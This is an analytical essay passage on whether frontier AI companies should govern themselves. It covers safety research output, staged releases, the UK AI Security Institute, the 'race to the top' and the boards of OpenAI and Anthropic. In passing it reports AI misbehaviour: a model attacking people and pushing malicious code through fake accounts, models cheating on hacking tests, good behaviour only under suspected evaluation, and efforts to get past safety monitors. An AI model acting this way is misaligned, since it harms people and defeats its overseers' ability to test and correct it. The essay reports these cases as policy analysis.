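The access argument is therefore at least as good a reason to make companies let careful outsiders in as it is for careful people to found companies. Anthropic's best answer is its point about putting research into practice. AISI could establish that Mythos 5 attacks people it describes as real, but only Anthropic could retrain the model, and a developer that did not care might do nothing. This is a strong reply, but it replaces the argument about what researchers need in order to learn with the premise that the outcome depends on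 who builds AI.

Another question is how close to the frontier a careful company has to be. *Core Views* says that safety research should not be stuck with systems "far behind the frontier", which leaves room for a company to stay a few months behind and avoid speeding up the race. Anthropic did roughly this when it held Claude back in 2022. The Zero Energy results are evidence against staying behind. OpenAI's models went from failing every time to succeeding every time in one generation, so a researcher with a model half a year old might have been studying one that still failed.

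A public laboratory could in principle have built frontier models solely for research. Anthropic noted in 2023 that training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Anthropic was arguing that AI could grow much further, but the comparison also suggests that governments could once have afforded to build their own models. Frontier development has since become much more expensive.

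### Who publishes safety research?

If safety research needs frontier companies, they should be doing a lot of it. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about making better use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness (how well a system copes with unusual inputs) and 9 about testing for dangerous capabilities. Only one involved building small examples of deceptive AI to study them. The researchers found none on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another or on keeping control of a model that may be working against its developer.

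Delaney and colleagues also asked what the companies stood to gain from each kind of research, in reputation, in compliance with regulation and in more useful products. Training on human feedback, which began as a safety technique, does well by this measure because it also made chatbots more helpful. They expected research on interactions between AI systems to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists or academics stepped in. Two years later, a group of OpenAI agents acting together was one of two things that convinced Amodei that the industry had to slow down.

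The count leaves out unpublished research, and the companies have sometimes had good reasons not to publish, since a paper on how a safeguard works may help someone defeat it. The count is also old, and the companies have since taken up at least some of the missing topics. By July 2026 several were running internal systems to monitor their own models, and AISI was trying to get past those monitors to find their weaknesses.

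Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) published a larger count, extending to March 2025, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They compared the same three companies, plus Meta and Microsoft, with six leading American universities, and found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Across all research on generative AI, company papers averaged about 78 citations and university papers about 22.

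Citations partly measure fame, and a paper from the maker of ChatGPT will find readers whatever its merits. The comparison also omits every other university, as well as nonprofits and government institutes, so it understates how much safety research happens outside the companies. Public money now funds some of this outside work. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects of an alignment research fund that it and its partners had increased to £27 million. Much safety research therefore happens outside the companies, though theirs is the most widely read.

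### Releasing models step by step

OpenAI argues for releasing models as well as building them. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator that now looks harmless, for about nine months because it feared misuse. It later came to see AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems rather than a single moment to prepare for. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it concludes that developers should learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

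Suppose a company releases a model that writes software well but can't yet carry out dangerous cyberattacks. Millions of people use it in ways that no tester thought of. Some get around its safeguards, and some rely on it for things it does badly. The company fixes what it can and trains the next model differently. Meanwhile, banks, schools and legislators get practice with a moderately capable system before they have to deal with a very capable one. If the company had worked in secret for five years and then released the final model, everyone would have had to learn all this at once.

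Strauss and colleagues support half of this argument. They think laboratory testing is not enough by itself, because a model's behaviour depends heavily on how people prompt it and on the software other businesses build around it. For example, a developer's own chatbot may have protections that are missing when another business connects to the same model.

The other half, that *society* learns, is more doubtful. Only the companies hold the records of how people use their models, the reports of what went wrong and the results of internal tests, so they can learn a lot from a release while everyone else learns only what reaches the news or the courts. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. The figure for universities was only 6 percent, and they had much less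 data to work with. Anthropic had built a tool called Clio to study conversations while protecting users' privacy, but it covered people who used Anthropic's own app and not businesses that connected through the API.

Learning from mistakes also requires that people survive the mistakes and can correct them. A developer can patch a model that gives bad legal advice, but it cannot recall a pathogen that a model helped someone release. A record without catastrophes is also only limited evidence of safety. If each of a company's 20 releases had carried a 14 percent chance of catastrophe, the company would still have had about a one in twenty chance of avoiding one (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). At the usual 95 percent confidence level, 20 releases without a catastrophe therefore rule out only risks above roughly 14 percent per release. This calculation assumes that every model carries the same risk, but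 the risk probably rises with capability.

OpenAI could reply that smaller failures tend to precede disasters. Airlines became very safe partly by investigating near misses, and a model that does minor damage today may reveal what a stronger one would do. This is probably the best argument for releasing models gradually. It depends on people reporting the near misses, and on the small failures resembling the large ones. A model that behaved well until it was powerful enough to get away with misbehaving would produce no small failures to learn from.

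The steps also have to be small, and far enough apart for people to adjust between them. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days in mid-November 2026, OpenAI launched the model a few days later, and AISI published its results on 1 December. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for hacking ability at launch, and AISI's results do not describe the public version, which has safeguards. But businesses still had very little time to prepare.

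Society learns even less from public releases about models that stay inside the company. The four Claude incidents all happened during tests, with the released products' safeguards switched off. One, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic did not find it until August. Experience with the public Claude would not have revealed it. Internal use also matters more as AI does more of the research. Amodei wrote in September that AI's growing ability to build its successors had been the main cause of faster progress since roughly the summer. A company could use an unreleased model for such work for months without giving society a chance to adapt to it.

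### Could anyone in government get it right?

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the expertise argument bluntly in May 2023. Futurism quotes him as telling NBC that "There's no one in the government who could get it right", and that nobody outside the industry could understand what was possible. Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, reported that Schmidt instead wanted "an agreement among the key players" to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts precautions to keep up with the others. Schmidt also worried that governments always make early rules too restrictive. He had chaired a US commission that recommended $40 billion of public investment in AI, so he was not simply hostile to government.

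This was a fairly accurate description of governments in the spring of 2023, when Britain was only just setting up the task force that became AISI. A year later, AISI had more than 30 technical staff, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, now its chief scientist, was one of three researchers, including Amodei, who proposed AI debate in 2018. Anthropic itself uses debate as an example of a method that needs large models.

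Since then the institute has produced results that no one holding Schmidt's view would have expected. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for breaking the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Constantin reported that models there formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had never seen in its earlier simulations. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to break in, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical".

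AISI has also disagreed with Anthropic about Anthropic's own models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. The difference matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test has not become safer. If AISI had not tested the models itself, the government would have had only Anthropic's explanation.

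The institute's record includes some embarrassing failures. It had deliberately left Mythos 5 connected to the internet, which was its normal practice at the time. AISI's *Incident Report* says its security team discovered the problem on 28 July through unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. Schmidt might see this as proof of his point, although Anthropic's tests also let Claude into real systems, through an error in setups that an outside partner had built, and one of those incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. AISI also underestimated how fast the models were improving. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out for much longer.

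A more serious limitation is that testing models is a different skill from writing rules. AISI has shown that public employees can discover what frontier models do, sometimes before their public release, but this doesn't show that a legislature can turn such knowledge into sensible law. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, accept much of Schmidt's premise, assuming that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices and that regulators have limited expertise and information. But they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at prescribing them in detail.

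They therefore recommend that governments first make broad principles compulsory, such as a duty to keep frontier systems safe and secure. The companies would work out how to comply, while regulators and outside experts watched them closely. As governments learned more, they would add specific rules, like a fixed procedure for testing dangerous capabilities. This addresses Schmidt's worry about premature restrictions without leaving the companies to judge themselves.

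AISI's weakness is that it depends on the companies. It has described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations", and has made agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Only OpenAI could supply an unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards switched off. So far AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test those of other companies. A company that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating. There is no sign that this has softened AISI's reports, and the one on Mythos 5 was not flattering to Anthropic. One odd result of the arrangement is that the British government can examine China's open-weight models whenever it likes but needs permission to look closely at the leading American ones.

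### Secrecy and the knowledge gap

Companies know more about their models than governments do, for reasons that call for different remedies. Part of their advantage is skill, which governments can hire, as Britain did. Part of it is information that the companies keep to themselves, such as training methods, incident reports and the results of internal tests. But the companies have not yet answered some of the most important questions either, such as how to make very powerful systems behave reliably. Anthropic's interpretation of its own models' behaviour was still open to dispute in October 2026. The companies may have better guesses than a government on such questions, but they have no settled knowledge that would entitle them to decide alone.

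Governments know less than AI companies partly because the companies keep information secret, and that part of the gap is a poor argument for self-regulation. If ignorance disqualified governments from making rules, a company could avoid rules by revealing less. A government could require companies to report serious incidents, hand over test results, or admit embedded evaluators, and then judge for itself whether it knew enough to regulate. Schmidt's objection has less force against such requirements, because officials can compel disclosure without knowing in advance which safety methods will work.

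The companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues mention that disclosure could help competitors, give foreign governments useful information, and show attackers how to defeat safeguards. These are mostly objections to publishing everything, and they apply much less to telling a regulator in confidence, though a regulator that held every frontier company's secrets would be an attractive target for spies.

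Another obstacle, as Strauss and colleagues point out, is that records of how a model harmed people could be used against the company in court. They suggest giving companies some legal protection in return for opening their data to researchers. They also note that aviation, car making and pharmaceuticals have independent testing and mandatory disclosure, and that AI had no equivalent in 2025.

Disclosure would be of little use to a government that could not understand it. Anthropic's search for incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and the company needed its own model to read even the suspicious ones. A regulator with the same files would need engineers, a lot of computing power, and probably an AI system it trusted more than the one under investigation. This is why Schuett and colleagues want governments to build expertise urgently, while the rules are still general.

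## Does a careful leader make its rivals more careful?

One careful company can do only so much if the others are careless, so the case for having one at the frontier is far stronger if its habits spread to its competitors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they do, and calls this the "race to the top". In November 2026 he described it as showing that responsible practices are possible, and then using "market-like forces" to bring them about in the rest of the industry. He does not mean racing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

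The opposite of a race to the top is a race to the bottom, which Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, treats as a collective action problem. All the companies would be better off if they all took precautions, but each expects to gain by cutting its own. Felstead wants them to cooperate, for example by testing one another's models, sharing reports of near misses, or agreeing to pause at set danger levels. A lawyer himself, he warns that American antitrust law may deter them, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Much of the appeal of a race to the top is that it needs no agreement, because each company acts alone and for its own reasons.

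### How it is supposed to work

The simplest way to spread good practice is to publish it. If Anthropic finds a better way to block requests for help with bioweapons and publishes it, a rival can copy the method for much less than it cost to invent.

Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and Amodei writes that many joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each one who accepts to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible in an industry that competes so hard for researchers, but Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but argues that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud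 of, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much recruits care about the practice.

Amodei says only that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. For instance, a bank might choose the model whose developer publishes its test results, which would give the developer that lost the contract a reason to publish its own. A newspaper that praises one company's policy may ask the others why they don't have one.

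Finally, Amodei expects detailed risk analyses to improve society's oversight of AI, but Anthropic has reported disappointing results. When it revised its safety framework in February, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped a model crossing a preset danger threshold would provide evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models came to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. It concluded that its own uncertainty weakened its case to others.

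Amodei admits that Anthropic speeds up the field, which creates "a real tension" in the strategy because the same lead also helps a company raise its rivals' standards. He says Anthropic has handled this imperfectly for six years and has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because even Anthropic's own precautions are, in his view, woefully inadequate.

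### Telling the two races apart

Whether competition makes companies more careful should depend on how the cost of a precaution compares with the value of a reputation for care. To use invented numbers, suppose a month of extra testing costs a company $100 million in sales to a rival that does not wait. If a reputation for care brings in recruits and customers worth $30 million, both companies will skip the month. If the reputation is worth $120 million, both will do the testing, even if neither cares about safety for its own sake. Cheap precautions should therefore spread easily, and expensive ones only when the reward is large. As the market grows, a month's delay costs more, so a precaution that was once worth its cost may no longer be.

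The best evidence for a race to the top would be a rival adopting an expensive practice soon after the leader did, without a government asking for it, and either crediting the leader or complaining of losing recruits. Evidence for a race to the bottom would be companies releasing models sooner, testing them less or loosening their rules because of what a competitor had done. If rivals were following the leader, some of them should also back down when it does.

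### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic's favourite example is the safety framework. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals.

OpenAI followed three months later, but in between, Britain had asked leading companies to set out their safety policies in nine areas before its AI Safety Summit that autumn. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, listed "responsible capability scaling" first and linked to the policies of seven companies. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, which announced that a framework was coming, began by mentioning the summit and the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies had made in July, before Anthropic's policy existed.

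OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, supports both explanations. OpenAI described the framework as one way of meeting the July commitments, and also recognised other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies". Those words linked to METR's page on the subject, not Anthropic's.

Google DeepMind took eight months to adopt a similar framework, somewhat longer than the "within a few months" that Anthropic states for both rivals. A footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists the British government's paper, METR, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's as sources for the approach, which is good evidence that the companies were learning from one another. But the timing suggests a government deadline. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced it on 17 May, four days before governments unveiled a new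 set of company pledges at a summit in Seoul. One observer was so disappointed by the framework's vagueness that they hoped, in the forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, that the company had simply been rushing to publish something in time.

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025 (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). There were three frameworks when METR first compared them in August 2024. By March 2025, just after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements* (2025) listed twelve. Meta said in its framework that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitment, according to ConductAtlas' *Commitment Origin*.

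The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve companies. Six of the original sixteen signatories were missing, including Mistral, Samsung and IBM. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), Williams and Freund also counted twelve companies, including Anthropic. If recruits and customers had been the main force, a few more companies should have joined during that year. The pattern looks much more like companies meeting a deadline.

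Anthropic still deserves much of the credit. The governments at Seoul asked for a kind of document that already existed, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* said that developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". Officials would have found it much harder to get sixteen signatures if no company had ever produced one. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, which accused Anthropic of presenting its policy misleadingly, still granted that the policy was probably a substantial catalyst for the others. Anthropic had also hoped from the start that such policies would inform laws, so influence through governments was part of its plan. But most of the companies seem to have followed because governments asked them to, which Amodei's account of recruits and invisible hands leaves out.

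Publishing a framework also takes little effort. A company can copy the form of a policy without its substance, so publishing a framework doesn't show how much it is worth.

### Filters, reports and restraint

A more demanding practice is using classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, with classifiers as the main defence. It says that some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers, though it doesn't say which companies or when.

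Government pressure explains less here. The Seoul pledges called for safeguards in general terms and did not mention classifiers. A better rival explanation is that several companies faced the same problem at about the same time. OpenAI's 2023 framework had already ruled out deploying any model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. OpenAI later found that versions of its deep research system without safeguards were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, as METR notes. It would have needed some defence whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic's example may have made that defence quicker or cheaper to build, which would be a real but smaller benefit.

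In February 2026, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, giving its assessment of the overall risk from its models and its reasons for going ahead. The reports also cover models that it uses only internally, if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund, researchers writing for the governance institute GovAI, found that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. They wrote within weeks of the announcement, so their finding is only weak evidence that Anthropic failed to influence its rivals. If rivals did start publishing similar reports, it would be hard to tell whether they were following Anthropic, because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice expect companies to provide broadly similar information. The same problem applies to embedded evaluators, which a White House accord advocated across the industry soon after Anthropic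 committed to them.

The clearest case of rivals not following a careful leader is older and involved a large commercial sacrifice. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the next year. Companies copied a document and perhaps a filter, but not this delay. These cases fit the invented numbers fairly well, though there are too few of them to prove much.

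### Evidence of a race to the bottom

When Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause in February 2026, it gave its competitors' behaviour as a reason. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is almost exactly what one would expect in a race to the bottom, and it happened at the company that had presented its strategy as the alternative. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has also warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

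Anthropic changed its starting point for future safeguards but, as Williams and Freund point out, did not lower any it already had. Under the old policy, Anthropic planned strong protections and could lower them if its competitors had not adopted similar ones. Under the new policy, it starts with weaker protections and adopts the stronger ones if other companies do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better than its own, provided the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund think this promise supports a race to the top. It could if one company moved first and the others had made the same promise, but it would have no effect if every company waited for another to move.

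Williams and Freund also worry that rivals will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Another critic asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so weakening its policy may influence them as much as strengthening it.

The evidence on testing is more mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute had only four days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI also ran its own tests, and one short test by an outside body doesn't show that testing in general has become shorter. Anthropic's laboratory trial may be more informative, because Anthropic says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Faster releases can therefore leave a company with results for an older model, even if it spends as much time on testing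 as before.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind?

A company could try to get the influence without the acceleration by never releasing the most capable model. At least two people who talked to Amodei came away believing that this was Anthropic's plan.

In *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, a forum discussion from March 2024, the pseudonymous writer Gwern described a conversation from late October 2022. As Gwern understood it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research but give customers only "second-best" ones. It would wait for somebody else to raise the standard of publicly available models and then catch up, so that it stayed relevant without driving the race. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and an early investor in Anthropic, had the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier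 with a launch", according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

Anthropic publicly took a similar but weaker position. Its 2023 *Core Views* said that it had begun deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had narrowed. Amodei had said in a podcast interview that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build far bigger models than other organisations, but should work reasonably close to the state of the art. The first two generations of Claude fitted this description, since both were weaker than GPT-4.

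When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that Claude 3 set "new industry benchmarks". It also said it believed that being at the frontier was the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes. Critics in the forum discussion also recalled a leaked investor pitch that is hard to reconcile with a plan to come second. In it, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

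Defenders had several answers. The most factual was that Claude 3 barely advanced the frontier, if at all. Anthropic's launch table compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. A participant who collected the scores found that a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo, beat Claude 3 on every benchmark for which both had scores. Anthropic had acknowledged higher scores for GPT-4 Turbo in a footnote. One critic thought this defense didn't help, because either Claude 3 did not beat its peers, which made the announcement misleading, or it did, which made the earlier assurances misleading.

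An Anthropic employee wrote that, before joining, they had never thought the company ruled out advancing the state of the art. Its strategy had seemed "more amorphous" to them, combining careful thought about when to release models with advancing capabilities for the sake of safety work. They said that since September 2023 Anthropic's explicit policy had been to build and deploy whatever its safety framework allowed. A critic replied that a company that meant to stay behind the state of the art could just as well have adopted the same framework, and that Anthropic had never announced a change.

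Gwern did not think the investor pitch contradicted the private assurances. The market might end up with two companies so far ahead that nobody else would spend $10 billion trying to join them. Anthropic could then stay in second place permanently and still be out of newcomers' reach. Others found it hard to believe that investors would put billions into a company that had promised never to sell the best product.

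The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic broke a formal promise. Its critics concede that it never made a public commitment, and the strongest testimony is two people's impressions of what Amodei told them. But those impressions agree with each other and with what Anthropic did until 2024. Anthropic also benefited from these impressions, because engineers and donors who worried about a race had a reason to prefer a company that seemed to be staying out of it. If many of its supporters misunderstood the plan, Anthropic could easily have corrected them. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* post complained that the company still hadn't, even after the argument over Claude 3.

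By November 2026 Amodei was openly arguing that the race to the top works better from a leading position, and he wrote of Anthropic's "commercial lead". He also wrote that "our theory of change remains the same today". That may be true of the broad idea, but Gwern and Moskovitz understood the plan differently in its early years.

### Influence and acceleration from the same company

The break-even calculation for a careful company looks better if the company also makes its rivals safer, because that benefit counts against any risk it adds by speeding up the race. Nobody has measured either effect, but they partly depend on the same things, so it is hard to have much of one without the other. Researchers who join Anthropic because of its reputation for care also help it build more capable models. Customers who choose it for the same reason provide revenue for more chips. Even from a frank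 analysis of a dangerous new capability, competitors learn that the capability is within reach.

A leader's effect on its rivals' precautions may not last as long as its effect on their capabilities. A company can withdraw a precaution when competition gets harder, as Anthropic did with part of its policy, while knowledge of how to build a more capable model stays in the industry. Precautions last longer once the law requires them, as California's does for safety frameworks. Anthropic can fairly count that requirement as a lasting result of its example, along with whatever its rivals have learned from its published methods.

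None of this shows that Anthropic had to lead. Its best-documented success, the safety framework, dates from September 2023, when its best public model was well behind OpenAI's. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. To justify being first, he would have to show that the extra influence outweighs the extra acceleration, which the examples so far don't do.

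Anthropic's best reply is that a company may not be able to stay in second place. If it always waited for others, it might raise less money, lose its best researchers and fall too far behind for anyone to copy it. Participants in the Claude 3 discussion saw that the argument depended on this, and one asked the others to predict how much less money Anthropic would raise if it released its models a given number of months after OpenAI's. Anthropic has not tested the effect of such a delay since it stopped holding Claude back.

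## Can a company bind itself against its own commercial interest?

The companies' fifth and last premise is that they will hold back when safety requires it, even when doing so hurts them. Outsiders learn little from such a promise while it is easy to keep. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

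Companies often bind themselves to costly commitments by signing contracts. A firm that rents an office for ten years has to keep paying even if it regrets the lease, because the landlord can sue. A promise to pause AI development has no comparable counterparty who can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to address this by giving people with no financial stake some power over the company, and both have published conditions under which they would slow down or stop development.

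### OpenAI's nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI began as a charity, so it had no shareholders. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing than donors would give, and it set up a company that could take investment. The charity's board controlled this company and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

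OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and the charity would receive anything beyond that. The cap determined who would get the money if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but investors who had not yet reached it had as much reason to want higher profits as investors with no cap. Most of the restraint on profit-seeking therefore had to come from the board.

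The board used its power on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Investors had no vote on this, including Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. But Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The dismissal had also put in doubt a deal, valuing the company at $86 billion, in which many of them had been about to sell shares. Within five days the board had agreed to Altman's return, and two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were to leave the board.

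Toner and McCauley concluded in The Economist in May 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." They had once thought OpenAI's unusual structure might work, but now wanted governments to regulate.

This is only one case, and the board gave no examples of Altman's lack of candour, so employees had little reason to take its side. A law firm's review, which OpenAI summarised in March 2024, attributed his dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. Staff might behave differently if a board stopped a dangerous model and explained why. The crisis does show that a board can have legal control of a company while the employees who make it valuable are free to leave. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, largely the same people would probably have built similar models at Microsoft, where no charity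 would have controlled their work.

### What replaced the cap

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer control the company. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Investors exchanged their capped claims on profit for ordinary shares with no cap. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the share price rises enough.

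The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model. Under conditions that OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety or security. The new structure is stronger than the old one in this respect, because no state official backed such a rule before. But almost the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. The Foundation also has its own reason to want the company to grow, because the wealth it plans to spend on good causes now rises and falls with OpenAI's share price.

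Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, sued the company, alleging that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not settle whether the Foundation would stop OpenAI from doing something dangerous but profitable.

The case also shows how few people can hold a charity to its mission. OpenAI is supposed to benefit the public, but ordinary people generally cannot sue a charity for straying from its purpose. Enforcement falls to attorneys general, and the two responsible for OpenAI had already accepted its new structure. The plaintiff who reached trial was one of the richest men in the world and owned a competitor.

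### Anthropic's Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), which registered its shares for sale, its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's takeover of Twitter to explain the difference this makes. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to own it, but his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than shareholders' financial interests.

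Directors who are allowed to consider the public interest can still give it very little weight. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic conceded that its legal form does not make directors accountable to the public or give them a reason to serve it. Anthropic created the Trust to do both. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they hold a special class of stock whose main power is to elect and remove some of the directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees would choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three.

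According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Trust now elects four of the seven board members, but filling one of those four seats requires additional approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

The trustees have no general power to forbid a release. If they thought a model too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them, and those directors would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, doubts that this indirect power will matter much, because the trustees have no authority over day-to-day decisions. A former employee thinks the Trust has no meaningful power. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, quotes both from interviews with The Verge. Anthropic never meant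 the trustees to manage the company, and it wrote in 2023 that they would deal mainly with extreme events. Directors who know that the trustees can remove them may also behave well without being told, but no public clash between the Trust and management has shown whether they do.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees, who have since chosen their own successors for one-year terms. Only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remains from the original group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the other three current trustees as the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. The original group included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher, but no current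 trustee has that background. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the current group looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A former central banker may well be better than a researcher at standing up to a chief executive. But the trustees would have to rely on others to judge whether a model was dangerous, and the people who know most about the model work for Anthropic.

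### Who can overrule the Trust?

In September 2026 Anthropic was asking its shareholders to give its seven co-founders voting control, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders now jointly own one share that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, however many other shares Anthropic issues. They use it to elect the three directors whom the Trust does not elect. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

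Anthropic's voting structure protects it well against the most obvious commercial pressure, which comes from shareholders. The people who bought its shares in November cannot outvote the founders in a general vote, which weakens Tangermann's argument that a listed Anthropic will answer to its shareholders first. Amazon and Google, which own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company, hold stock that carries no general vote.

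The founders' share offers no protection against the founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, who also chairs the board. Only the Trust offers that protection, and it can be overruled. In 2023 Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and let very large majorities of stockholders change its powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz reads the 2026 filing as now allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Anthropic has created a separate class of stock for its employees that votes only on limited matters.

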